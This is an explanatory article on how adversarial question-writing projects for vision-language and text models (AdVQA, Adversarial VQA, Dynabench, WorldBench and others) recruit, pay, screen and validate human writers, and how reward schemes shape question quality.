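# Collecting Questions That Fool Vision-Language Models: How Writers Are Recruited, Rewarded and Checked

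## What adversarial question writing is and what it is for

Adversarial question writing is a way to build tests for AI models. People write questions, a current model answers them, and the organizers keep the questions the model gets wrong. Researchers developed the method on text-only models and then applied it to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

The standard task for such a model is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about a photograph. A VQA benchmark is a fixed set of image-question pairs, each with reference answers supplied by people. Researchers run many models on the same set and compare their accuracy.

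That comparison works only while the percentages differ. When the best models all score about the same, the benchmark is saturated, and it is hard to tell whether a new model is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error (roughly the gap that chance alone would produce) and call the result R. Their index, exp(−R²), is near 1 when chance could explain the gap and near 0 when it could not. By this measure, they found 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks saturated.

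The count is less reliable than it looks, because Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model gets 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth best gets 88%, their index is 0.82, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, the same gap would be more than four standard errors and the index would be practically zero. When they tried counting every question, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. They also left out every benchmark with images.

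The best-known case for images is VQA v2, for years the most widely used VQA dataset. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) reported that the strongest models they tested scored about 74% on it. People scored about 81%, short of 100% because they disagree with one another. Yet people could easily make the same kind of model fail by asking it new questions. The researchers therefore had people write such questions, and built their dataset, AdVQA, from 28,522 that fooled a leading model of the day.

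One of their images shows a cat wearing a tie. The question in the older dataset is whether the cat looks happy, and all three models in the comparison give the reference answer, no. The AdVQA question, from Sheng and colleagues, is how many cartoon drawings there are on the cat's tie. The correct answer is four, but two of the models answer 1 and the third answers 2. A person can answer in a few seconds, perhaps after a closer look, but a model has to find the tie, separate the drawings from one another and count them, and counting was one of the things these models did worst. The easy question is arguably also the worse one, because a random guess is right half the time and whether a cat looks happy is a matter of opinion.

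Researchers collect adversarial questions to find where a model fails, to train the next model on those failures, and to compare models. The last use is disputed. In a talk abstract for *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University accepted the method for diagnosis and training but called it "essentially impossible" to build a usable fixed benchmark this way. He argued that the questions can drift away from the task they should represent, and that models can score lower because they resemble the one the writers were attacking.

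In an older sense of "adversarial" in machine learning, an algorithm changes a model's answer by adding noise to an image's pixels that is too faint for a person to see. The right answer stays the same because the picture still shows the same thing. A question writer leaves the picture alone and asks something new, so people have to establish the right answer. Resistance to pixel noise doesn't seem to help much with these questions. VILLA, a model whose training included adversarial perturbations, scored 25.8% on the AdVQA test that Sheng and colleagues ran, while UNITER, without that training, scored 26.9%.

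### From the "smart robot" to Dynabench

Question writers have been asked to stump machines since the VQA task began. The instructions for the original 2015 VQA dataset, which Sheng and colleagues quote, told writers to ask something that a "smart robot probably can not answer". Writers had no model to test their questions on, so they had to guess what a machine would find hard and could not check whether they were right.

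Text-only work added a live model that answers while the writer works. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited trivia enthusiasts who write for Quizbowl, a competition in which players interrupt a long question as soon as they know the answer. The interface showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that led to them. In one example, the answer is Johannes Brahms, and the writer begins with a clue naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The model answers correctly at once because Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaces the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the model switches to Chopin. Later, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" leads the model back to Brahms, so the writer puts it in German. Someone who knows Brahms can still answer the question, but matching familiar strings no longer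 works.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a cycle. The task was natural language inference, also text only. Given a passage and a statement, the model labels the statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Writers composed statements that the model would misjudge. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the collected examples and asked writers to fool that one, repeating the process for three rounds. The idea was that a test updated along with the models would not saturate the way a fixed test does.

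Facebook's AI research group built a general platform for this, Dynabench, and opened it in September 2020 with four text tasks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe the aim as finding examples that a model gets wrong but another person would get right. Other people check the examples that fool the model, and the share of attempts that succeed in fooling it is a measure of how good the model is. Sheng and colleagues used the platform to collect AdVQA, which they believed was the first use of the approach beyond text alone. By September 2021, outside researchers could apply to run their own tasks (Facebook AI, 2021).

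Meta AI's launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), promised that the process "cannot saturate" and would be less prone to bias. The first promise holds, at best, for the process and not for the datasets it produces, each of which is as fixed as any other. On bias, the announcement noted that "2" is very often the right answer to a "how many" question in VQA, and argued that a live model would push writers away from such patterns. In the AdVQA data of Sheng and colleagues, "2" was still the most common answer to number questions, and always answering "2" would have been right for 31% of them.

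Facebook has since handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs benchmarks of computer hardware. Facebook Research's old code repository, *Dynabench*, now only redirects developers to the new one. MLCommons counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples when it announced its plans for the platform. Funding appears to be a weak point, since in late 2024 the goals of MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* still included finding a sustainable way to fund the research.

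People still use the Dynabench software, though recent uses have little to do with fooling models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes Dynabench as the host of leaderboards for a contest in training language models on small amounts of text. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, adapted the latest version so that volunteers could mark the language of lines of web text, and collected labels until November 2025. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) attributes the platform's limited reach to its centralized infrastructure and the difficulty of scaling up annotation, but the paper proposes its own replacement, so its criticism may not be impartial. It is unclear whether the public site still accepts model-fooling examples as of late 2026.

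### What a good question needs

A good adversarial question fools the model and has one correct answer. Without a single correct answer, someone can call any reply wrong. Sheng and colleagues give "What is the person doing?" as a bad example, for a picture with no people in it or with several people doing different things.

The question must also depend on the image. Asking for the capital of the USA doesn't test vision. Sheng and colleagues told their validators that the image must be both necessary and sufficient for the answer. Ordinary VQA questions often don't meet this standard. BERT, a language model that never saw the pictures, scored 39% on VQA v2 and 27% on AdVQA, probably largely by learning which answers are common. The sufficiency requirement seems to have been applied more loosely, since the researchers list missing outside knowledge among the reasons models failed on AdVQA.

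People should find an adversarial question easy, or at least no harder than an ordinary one. Otherwise the test may just be measuring obscurity. The best early check on this comes from text-only Quizbowl work. Wallace and colleagues mixed sixty adversarial questions with sixty from a national high school championship and read them to experienced players. The players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed in earlier on the adversarial questions, and that difference probably wasn't due to chance. A model that no one had written questions against scored 54.1% on regular questions but only 32.4% on the first batch of adversarial ones. These were strong quiz players, though, and how easy a question is depends on who is answering it.

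Finally, the failure should reveal a weakness that matters beyond the one model the writer faced, which it doesn't always do. In a later round, Wallace and colleagues had writers attack a neural network, and the resulting questions caused little difficulty for an older system based on text search. For questions about images, the evidence is mixed. Sheng and colleagues retrained the model their writers had fooled, from a different random starting point, and its score rose from 10% to 27%, so the writers had partly found quirks of a single trained copy. But most of the other vision-language models also scored between 25% and 29%, far below their scores on VQA v2, which suggests that most of what the writers found was weaknesses the models share.

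### Why a reward for fooling the model is not enough

The model's failure is the only requirement of a good question that can be checked while the writer is still working. Other people or other models have to check the rest later, which adds cost.

Suppose a writer earns a bonus whenever the model's answer differs from the writer's own. The question about the four drawings on the tie earns the bonus, but so does asking what "the person" is doing in a crowded street, or miscounting the drawings as five and marking the model wrong for saying four. The bad questions are also quicker to write. A vague question can work on the first attempt, whereas Sheng and colleagues report that each question that fooled the model on AdVQA took about five tries and four minutes. Even without cheating, a writer who misreads the picture gets the same encouraging feedback as one who has found a real blind spot,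 and has every reason to write another question like it.

In both of the large early collections, checkers rejected a good part of the apparent successes. Writers for Sheng and colleagues claimed to have fooled the model with 43.7% of their 75,669 questions, and validators confirmed 37.7%, so about one claim in seven failed. In the text-only collection of Nie and colleagues, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of examples, and other people confirmed the writer's label in about half of those cases (9.5% of all examples). Some rejected claims came from sound questions that the model had answered correctly. The figures show that bad claims are common, but they can't show that the reward caused them, because neither project ran a comparison group under a different incentive scheme.

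The problem should also get worse as models improve, because sound questions fool the model less often while faulty ones still register as fooling it. Suppose 10 of every 100 submitted questions are faulty and always register as fooling the model. If the model misses 40% of the 90 sound questions, the collection contains 36 real failures and 10 false ones, so 22% of it is faulty. If the model misses only 5% of the sound questions, there are four or five real failures and the same 10 false ones, so more than two thirds of the collection is faulty. The rounds run by Nie and colleagues fit this pattern. People confirmed 62% of the apparent model errors in the first round and 49% in each of the next two, when writers faced stronger models. The passages, the pay and the number of permitted tries also changed, however, so the stronger models may not account for the whole drop.

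Assuming that ten questions in a hundred are faulty is not pessimistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found that 2% of the questions in one widely used text-only mathematics benchmark and 42% in another were invalid, and the people who wrote those benchmarks were not trying to trick a model. Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong makes faulty questions a larger share of the set than they would be in an ordinary benchmark.

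Organizers can respond by changing what they pay for, by checking more, or by making payment depend on the checks, as Nie and colleagues did when they paid a bonus only after other people had confirmed the example. Jordan Boyd-Graber of the University of Maryland, who worked on the Quizbowl project, told the 2022 workshop that incentives have to get people to use the system, to write interesting questions that humans can answer, and to challenge the model. A flat bonus for fooling the model gives writers no incentive to make their questions interesting or answerable. The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* listed how to motivate writers well among the field's "currently under-explored" themes.

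## Setting up the task: images, models and the writing interface

Anyone running an adversarial collection has to decide which images to show, which model answers, how long a writer must keep trying and what help the writer gets. Each decision changes which questions are collected. AdVQA is the best case to examine because Sheng and colleagues described nearly every choice they made.

Their writers worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. A new writer first scrolled through 11 sample questions, some valid and some not, and took a seven-question quiz on telling good questions and answers from bad ones. Anyone who failed got an explanation and a second try with different questions. The main task showed a photograph and a text box, and a magnifier enlarged whatever part of the photograph the mouse was on. The writer typed a question, the model answered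 at once, and the writer judged whether the answer was right. If it was right, the writer tried another question about the same photograph. If it was wrong, the writer reported a success and the question went to other people for checking.

### Choosing the images

Sheng and colleagues took the photographs for AdVQA from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes that also supplied the images for VQA v2. They used the parts of COCO that the model hadn't been trained on, but these photographs were still similar to its training images. Unfamiliar images are therefore unlikely to explain why the model did far worse on AdVQA than on VQA v2.

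In the same year, Li, Lei and colleagues instead avoided COCO in *Adversarial VQA*, because developers had already used much of the VQA v2 data, including its validation set, to train and tune the leading models. They began with captioned pictures from the web and later added Reddit images and film frames. This tests a model on a wider range of pictures, but the model can now fail because of the picture as well as the question. The kind of picture seemed to matter. Before any training on the new data, one model scored about 23% on questions about film frames and 20% on those about Reddit images. Li and colleagues suspect that film frames are easier because they mostly show people.

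Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, put most of their effort into choosing images, because a picture limits what anyone can ask about it. For example, a photograph with no writing in it can't be used to test reading. They started from seven broad domains, such as living things, scenes, and documents and charts. A language model proposed subdomains and then specific concepts, and the researchers pruned and merged the subdomains. The final list had 2,000 concepts, including crabs, comedy shows, shopping-cart pages and supply-and-demand curves. For nearly every concept, they ran image searches, typically looked at a few hundred candidates, and kept one. For robots, they found too few suitable pictures online and borrowed from an existing dataset. They preferred busy scenes to the single-object close-ups that search engines tend to return.

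A busy scene gives the writer more details to ask about. One WorldBench question asks what color hat most people in a crowd are wearing, and another asks what a red sign in the far distance means. Neither is about a concept that someone might have searched for to find the picture, and the rules didn't require it to be.

### Choosing the model, or models

Sheng and colleagues put a single model in the loop, MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 round of an annual contest on VQA v2. Using one model lets writers learn its weaknesses, but the retraining test described above showed that some of those weaknesses are specific to one trained copy.

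To make it harder for writers to learn any one model's quirks, Li and colleagues used three models, LXMERT and two sizes of UNITER, and the software picked one at random for each question. As a side effect, a writer could ask almost the same question again and succeed only because a different model answered it.

In WorldBench, every question went to three or four leading models at once, and the writer succeeded if at least one of them got it wrong. This is easier than fooling the best model. Suppose four models fail on 10%, 15%, 20% and 40% of a writer's questions, independently of one another. At least one of them will fail on 63% of the questions, though the best fails on only 10%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers the 63% figure, but it can't fall below the weakest model's 40%. A question in WorldBench has therefore fooled at least one leading model, but quite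 possibly only the weakest of the group.

The group also changed while the work was going on. The smallest set, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus-Instruct, answered 321 questions. For another 352, Yin and colleagues added a fourth model, Seed1.6-Vision. Gemini 3 Pro then took the place of Gemini 2.5 Flash for 779 questions. The last 542 faced an entirely new set: GPT-5.4-Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Instruct and Kimi K2.5. (These add up to 1,994, six short of the 2,000 questions in the benchmark.)

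The researchers changed the models because companies kept releasing better ones. If they had kept the first set, they would have spent months collecting questions that fooled models nobody considered leading anymore. But the changes mean that the questions passed different tests. Nearly three quarters had to fool only a model from one of the three earlier sets, and the newest models may answer those more easily than the rest. In 2021, Sheng and colleagues could finish a collection against one model before it became obviously outdated. That seems hard to do now unless the collection is very quick.

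### When the writer may stop

In AdVQA, writers could submit the task after one success or ten tries, whichever came first. They could also skip an image after three failed questions, an option Sheng and colleagues added because it can be hard to think of many questions about some pictures.

These practical details are part of the incentive scheme. The writer's bonus depended on other people confirming that the question was valid and that the model had got it wrong, but finishing the task depended only on the writer's own report.

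Successful questions took an average of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds, or about 43 seconds a try. At that rate, a writer who has failed three times and doesn't skip faces up to seven more tries, or about five minutes of work. The writer can end the task immediately by marking the model's next answer wrong. If that claim is false, the writer loses the bonus but saves up to about five minutes. Whether this is worthwhile for the writer depends on the size of the bonus and the chance of an honest success. Writers may also make false claims without meaning to cheat, since someone who is tired and unsure whether the model's answer is quite right has a reason to decide that it isn't.

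The temptation to claim a false success grows as models get better, because an honest success takes more tries while a false claim takes only one. If each honest try succeeds one time in five, a writer with a ten-try limit needs 4.5 tries on average, and 11% of tasks end without a success. If a better model cuts the success rate to one in twenty, the average rises to 8 tries, and 60% of tasks end without a success.

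Stopping at the first success probably also makes the questions more alike. Once a writer knows that the model can't count, a counting question is the quickest way to finish, and the rule doesn't reward looking for a more unusual failure. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering (Supplementary Material)* reports that 28% of the questions in AdVQA's validation set begin with "how many". That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because writers working against a live model would turn to counting under almost any stopping rule, and Sheng and colleagues tried only one.

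Letting writers skip images spares them from inventing bad questions about dull pictures, but it may also bias the collection, since writers will tend to skip the pictures that the model handles well. Sending each image to several people reduces this bias, because one writer may find a question for an image that another skipped.

Li and colleagues allowed five tries instead of ten. They also had writers rate the model's answer as "definitely correct", "not sure" or "definitely wrong", and only "definitely wrong" counted as a success. The writer then had to type the correct answer. Writers could therefore mark doubtful cases as such, and falsely claiming success took a little more work. Three writers saw each image.

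WorldBench's writers revised each question until a model failed, and Yin and colleagues mention neither a maximum number of tries nor a way to skip an image. Each of the 2,000 images has one question, so writers had to find a failure for every image. This guarantees coverage, but it puts the most pressure on writers when they work on the images that models handle best.

A further difficulty, which hardly arose in 2021, is that current models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose a question is easy and each of four models answers it wrongly 3% of the time. A single check against all four will record at least one failure 11% of the time. If the writer rewords the question and checks it five times, that chance rises to 46%. The writer then sees a success, although none of the models has real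 trouble with the question. Organizers could guard against this by putting the final version to the failed model several more times.

Another approach is to let writers submit questions whether or not they fool the model. In a text-only experiment, *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked writers for five questions per passage and paid a bonus for each one that fooled the model. Writers who failed to fool it missed the bonus but didn't have to spend extra time trying again. The researchers assigned writers at random, and those with a live model and a bonus took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, compared with 57.2 for those with neither. Bartolo and colleagues note that time gaps were larger in earlier text projects, where writers had to fool the model before submitting. But that comparison is between separate projects, and none of these researchers randomly assigned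 writers to different rules for when they could stop.

### From claimed to validated successes

AdVQA's writers reported for themselves when a question had fooled the model. Two validators then looked at the image, the question and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct and whether the question was valid. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie. The question entered the dataset only if at least two people considered it valid.

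In the collection that Sheng and colleagues first reported, validators rejected 4,552 claimed successes, or about 14%. In the final version of the paper, they reported a much larger collection of 208,932 questions. Writers claimed success on 85,537 of these (40.94%), and validators confirmed 75,571 (36.17% of all questions), so about 12% of claims failed. Sheng and colleagues kept 46,807 of the confirmed questions, sampling one or two per image so that no writers would dominate the dataset.

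A rejection rate of 12% to 14% suggests that outright cheating was rare, or at least that validators rarely caught it. The bonus rule, the quiz and the skip option may all have helped, but their effects can't be separated because every writer worked under all three.

The fooling rates are harder to interpret because the reported totals probably leave out many failed tries. If each of the 28,522 confirmed successes in the first collection took 5.25 tries, writers must have typed about 150,000 questions, twice the reported total of 75,669. The larger collection has the same discrepancy. Counted per try, writers fooled the model at most about 20% of the time, not the 38% that the published figures seem to imply.

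After validation, ten other people answered each question, as is usual for VQA datasets. They could tick a box marked "unanswerable". The researchers also planted questions whose answers they already knew, and barred anyone who failed three of them.

This last stage turned up problems that the validators had missed. Among questions that call for neither a number nor a yes or no, "unanswerable" was the most common answer. A model that always gave it would have scored about 9% on those questions. On other questions, people gave conflicting answers. One question that passed validation asks how many people can be seen in a room. Five people answered 6, three answered 7, one answered 5 and one answered 8. The model may have been wrong, but the correct count is unclear.

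Instead of using separate validators, Li and colleagues sent each claimed success to nine more people, who answered the question themselves and rated their confidence. If more than three of them gave the model's answer, the researchers overruled the writer. They also removed questions on which nobody agreed. This may be a better test than AdVQA's, where validators judged the model's answer and could be swayed by seeing it. It also checks the writer's claim against several independent answers instead of two or three opinions.

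For WorldBench, Yin and colleagues checked all the questions by hand several times, then asked volunteers from outside the team to audit 100 questions picked at random. They turned the volunteers' complaints into general rules and had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, check every question against those rules and propose revisions. The researchers accepted the revisions they agreed with. If they agreed that a question was bad but disagreed with the proposed fix, they rewrote the question themselves.

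Yin and colleagues used the audit only to find kinds of mistakes, but a random sample of 100 is also enough for a rough estimate of how many questions are faulty. If the volunteers had found 10 bad ones, for example, the true share would probably be between 5% and 18%. The paper does not report a count for that sample or for a new one drawn after the revisions. It also does not describe running the models again on the revised questions. A question that fooled a model only because of its confusing wording may fool none of them once the wording is fixed.

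### Collecting in rounds

Sheng and colleagues collected questions once, against one fixed model. Li and colleagues used the cycle of collecting and retraining that Nie and colleagues had developed for text. In three rounds, they gathered 243,000 questions about 37,900 images.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image sources | Web | Web | Web, Reddit, films | All three |
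| Questions written | 93,100 | 70,400 | 79,500 | 243,000 |
| Claimed fooling rate | 48.9% | 56.1% | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Validated fooling rate | 35.2% | 49.0% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Mean tries | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per validated success | 71.0 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 |

Between the first two rounds, the validated rate rose from 35% to 49% on the same kind of web images, even though retraining should have made the models harder to fool. Li and colleagues suspect that the writers learned faster than the models did. Their reading of 300 questions from each round supports this, as writers seem to have worked out what the models were bad at and asked more questions of that kind. Counting questions rose from 23% of the sample to 30% and then 35%, and questions about how things in the picture relate to one another rose from 8% to about 28%.

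The rounds allow only a before-and-after comparison, and the models, the pictures and possibly the writers all changed between them. The third round is the hardest to interpret because the researchers also added new image sources, and they attribute the fall in the validated rate to the film frames. The second round's claimed rate is reported as 56.1%, but the counts behind it work out to 53.7%.

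Overall, about a quarter of the claimed successes on Adversarial VQA failed the checks, compared with 14% or less on AdVQA. The two teams checked claims so differently that these figures can't show whether incentives explain the gap. Pay can't be compared either, because Li and colleagues, who also recruited on Mechanical Turk, give neither a rate nor a bonus rule when they describe their procedure.

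The overall validated fooling rates are almost identical, at 38.1% for Li and colleagues and 37.7% for the first AdVQA collection. But writers needed an average of 1.6 tries per success for Li and colleagues and more than five for AdVQA. Part of this gap comes from Li and colleagues' lower cap on tries, and unfamiliar web pictures may have made their models easier to fool. The gap also supports the suspicion that the AdVQA rate leaves out many failed tries. Tries per success is probably the safer measure to compare across projects.

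Li and colleagues also removed questions by hand when a writer kept repeating the same pattern. This is a sensible precaution in any collection that rewards writers for fooling the model, since a trick that works on one picture will often work on many others.

### Help from a language model

AdVQA writers had a magnifier and some keyboard shortcuts, while WorldBench writers could use a language model. One button in the WorldBench interface produced a list of facts about the image, which writers could use or ignore. Another, labeled "Improve via GPT-5", polished the wording of the question, the answer choices and the explanation.

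GPT-5-Thinking was also one of the models that most of the questions had to fool. A writer who starts from a list of what it noticed may overlook the details it missed, which make the best questions. The writer may also copy one of its mistakes into the answer. Yin and colleagues didn't compare questions written with and without the tools, so we don't know how often either problem occurred or how much time the tools saved.

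The best evidence on writing assistants comes from the text-only experiment by Bartolo and colleagues. Writers read a Wikipedia passage, asked questions about it and highlighted the words that answered each one. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to one of twenty versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated examples in each. Base pay was the same in every version, but in those with a live model, writers also earned a bonus for each question that other people confirmed had fooled it.

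In most versions, the writer could also ask a second model for a suggested question and use it, edit it or ignore it. Bartolo and colleagues varied which questions this assistant had trained on and how it chose what to suggest. It could offer the questions it rated most likely, the ones the model in the loop was least sure about, or the ones that model seemed to get wrong. In some versions it also suggested an answer, so the writer didn't have to find one in the passage.

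| Version of the text-only task | Median seconds per question | Validated fooling rate | Median minutes per validated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live model, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 |
| No live model, assistant suggests questions the model gets wrong | 55.6 | 4.02% | 29 |
| Live model and bonus, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 |
| Live model, bonus, assistant also suggests answers: fastest version | 38.5 | 5.63% | 16 |
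| The same: highest fooling rate | 56.3 | 9.53% | 13 |
| The same: least time per success | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 |

Bartolo and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 30% and a fivefold increase in the fooling rate. Both figures are correct, but they come from different versions of the task. The version with the highest fooling rate was only about 8% faster than working without an assistant. The version in the last row is arguably the most useful for an organizer, since it cut the time per validated success from 81 minutes to 11.

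Most of the gain in speed came from the suggested answers. When the assistant suggested only questions, writers were slower than without it in six of nine versions, presumably because reading and fixing a difficult suggestion takes time, but they fooled the model more often in all nine. On average, writers asked the assistant for less than one suggestion per question.

The second and third rows of the table matter most for incentives. Writers with a live model and a bonus, but no assistant, fooled the model with 1.86% of their questions. The rate was 4.02% for writers who had neither the live model nor the bonus, but had an assistant that suggested questions the model already got wrong. The suggestions helped more than the reward, at least with this reward and this model. The live model and the bonus roughly tripled the rate compared with ordinary writing, but the researchers always introduced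 them together, so the experiment can't show how much the bonus contributed.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any of the comparisons between rounds or projects, but only 1,559 of the 1,931 participants contributed to the final datasets. If more people dropped out of some versions than others, the groups may no longer be alike. The fooling rate also counts only valid questions, so it doesn't show whether the assistants led writers to submit more faulty ones. They may have, because an assistant that picks questions the model seems to get wrong will also pick questions where its own answer is wrong.

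It is unclear how much of this carries over to images. In the text task, the answer is a few words in the passage, and a writer can check a suggestion by reading a sentence or two. An assistant for image questions has to work out the answer from the picture, and such models have often failed at counting small objects or reading distant signs. The writer would have to check each suggested answer against the picture, perhaps with the magnifier, so suggestions could save much less time than they did on text.

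## Recruiting writers and paying them by the hour, the question or the success

Crowdworkers hired through Mechanical Turk or similar marketplaces wrote most of the collections described so far. Other projects use freelancers, students, the researchers themselves, people who know a subject well, or hobbyists who write questions for fun. Crowdworkers usually get a fee for each task, students usually get an hourly wage, and hobbyists may work for a prize or for nothing.

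### Finding and screening writers

Crowdworkers are easy to recruit in large numbers, but many are unsuitable. The cheapest way to screen them is to check their marketplace records. For AdVQA, Sheng and colleagues admitted only workers in the US with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) required the same approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks for *Beat the AI*, a text-only collection of 36,000 questions about short passages. They also tried admitting only workers with "Masters" status, which Amazon gives to those with strong records. Quality was about the same, but the work came in at little more than a tenth of the speed.

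The AdVQA quiz checked whether workers could recognize a good question, which is easier than writing one, so a trial task gives organizers better information. For *Beat the AI*, applicants practiced writing questions and marking answers, then tried to beat the weakest of the project's three models. The researchers reviewed every applicant's work by hand, and 752 of 1,386 qualified. *WinoGAViL* (2022), a game in which players write clues that link pictures, required its clue writers to score above 40% at fooling the AI and above 80% at being solvable by people. The second requirement keeps out writers who fool the AI only by being obscure.

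Li and colleagues worried that crowdworkers would take shortcuts, either by lying about whether the model's answer was right or by asking questions unrelated to the image. But crowdworkers can also do bad work in good faith. For *POQue* (2022), a text-only project about events in stories with no model to fool, the researchers threw out the work of 26 crowdworkers. They judged that ten had acted in bad faith, while the other sixteen seemed to be trying but couldn't follow the instructions even after repeated feedback. A penalty that might have deterred the ten probably wouldn't have helped the others.

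Organizers can spend more on training when they hire freelancers. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes hiring writers on Upwork, a marketplace for contract work, to argue for possible answers to questions about a text. The 24 who finished a tutorial and a qualification task earned $36 for doing so. However, a small group's habits can shape the whole dataset, and a model trained on part of it may learn the writers' style instead of the task. Nie and colleagues checked for this in their text-only collection by reserving the examples from some crowdworkers for the test set. Models did about as well on those examples as on the rest, but the risk would be greater in a project with five writers.

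In some recent projects, the researchers write the questions themselves. For *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) built a benchmark of 1,391 visual puzzles, some written from scratch and some adapted from public aptitude tests. Three undergraduates helped them and were paid their university's standard hourly rate for student researchers. The researchers used no model in the loop and paid no bonus for difficulty. The benchmark was still hard for 2026 models. The best one averaged 70.9% on the abstract puzzles, while people scored 90.3% on a sample of them. However, the researchers had picked a kind of puzzle already known to be hard for models.

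The same small team writes and checks the puzzles, which is the weakness of this arrangement. Two team members had to solve each VRIQ puzzle and agree on the answer, but people who have built hundreds of such puzzles together may miss a second answer that would occur to an outsider. Twenty unpaid volunteers attempted a sample of 300 puzzles, which gives a partial check. They got nearly all the natural-image puzzles right, but about a tenth of their answers to the abstract ones were wrong, and it is unclear from the score alone whether those puzzles were hard or faulty.

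Volunteers also helped with WorldBench and CommonLID, both in 2026. These projects are too few and too different to show that the field is moving away from crowdworkers.

Subject experts and hobbyists know things that crowdworkers don't, so they are more likely to write questions that few other people can answer. They may also work for different rewards. Trivia experts who wrote for the text-only AdvQA, described in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung et al., 2024), competed for $1,100 in gift cards, while the project's crowdworkers earned over $10 an hour.

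### Wages, fees, bonuses and penalties

An organizer who pays by the hour also pays for slow or unlucky work. The writer has no reason to rush, but also no financial reason to keep looking for a difficult question. A fixed fee per question or task rewards speed. A success bonus rewards fooling the model, and its effect depends on who decides what counts as a success.

| Project | Base pay | Bonus | What earns the bonus |
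|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues, *Beat the AI* (text) | $2.00 per task of up to five questions | None described | |
| Nie and colleagues (text) | Rose as rounds got harder; no amounts given | Yes; no amount given | Fooling the model, once other people confirm it |
| *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) (text) | $0.75 per five questions | $0.15 per question | A wrong answer from the model |
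| *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) (text) | $2.00 per question | $1.00 per question | Fooling the model |
| *CoSIm* (2022) (images) | $0.35 per item | $0.02 per item, rising by $0.01 after every 25 good ones | High quality |
| *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (text) | $18 per passage | $7.43 per passage on average | How well readers judged the answers |
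| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (images) | Hourly student wage | None described | |

Organizers often set the fee per question by timing a pilot and aiming for an hourly rate. Two of the text projects in the table aimed for about $15 an hour. One paid $2.00 per question, expecting each to take about eight minutes, and the other paid 15 cents, expecting 36 seconds. A writer who works twice as fast as expected earns twice the intended hourly rate.

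A fixed fee also amounts to less per hour when the model is harder to beat. Workers on *Beat the AI* spent an average of 552 seconds on a task against the weakest model, and 722 and 686 seconds against the two stronger ones. At $2.00 a task, they earned about $13 an hour against the weakest model and $10 to $10.50 against the others. Nie and colleagues avoided this, at least partly, by raising pay as the rounds got harder. A confirmed success took 199 seconds on average in their first round, 355 in the second and 284 in the third. Matching the first round's pay per minute would have required paying 78% more per success in the second round and 43% more in the third.

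The bonus in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* could double a writer's pay, from 75 cents to $1.50 for five questions. As described, it depended only on the model's answer being wrong, and the researchers checked a small fraction of the questions by hand. A writer who marked the wrong words as the answer could therefore collect the bonus even when the model was right. Paying the bonus only after other people confirm the example, as in *Adversarial NLI* and AdVQA, prevents this.

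*CoSIm*, which asks how an imagined change would affect a pictured scene, rewarded writers for quality, with no model to fool. Its bonus started small, adding $3.50 to the $35 a writer earned for the first 100 good items, but it had no upper limit. From the 826th good item on, the bonus would have matched or exceeded the base fee. This rewards writers for staying and keeping up their standards, but it could leave a few prolific writers supplying much of the dataset.

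The usual penalty is exclusion. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues reviewed a sample of each worker's tasks after every batch. The sample grew slowly, from 6 tasks for a worker who had done 10 to 11 for one who had done 100. The researchers barred the 99 workers whose success rate fell below 80% and discarded everything those workers had written.

Small samples make such a rule unreliable. Two bad tasks out of six put a worker below 80%. In a single review of six tasks, this has an 11% chance of happening to a worker who gets one task in ten wrong, and a 58% chance for one who gets three in ten wrong. A single review therefore misses many careless workers and excludes some good ones, and repeated reviews exclude more of both.

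*POQue* was more lenient, paying anyone who seemed to have worked in good faith, even if their work wasn't used, and excluding workers only when feedback brought no improvement. This costs more, but it keeps workers from losing pay when the instructions are confusing.

Any rule that depends on validators also has to give them a reason to be careful. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, about a tenth of the validation tasks used items planted to test the validators. Those who got at least 80% of these items right earned a 50-cent bonus, and those who got fewer than 60% right lost access to later rounds.

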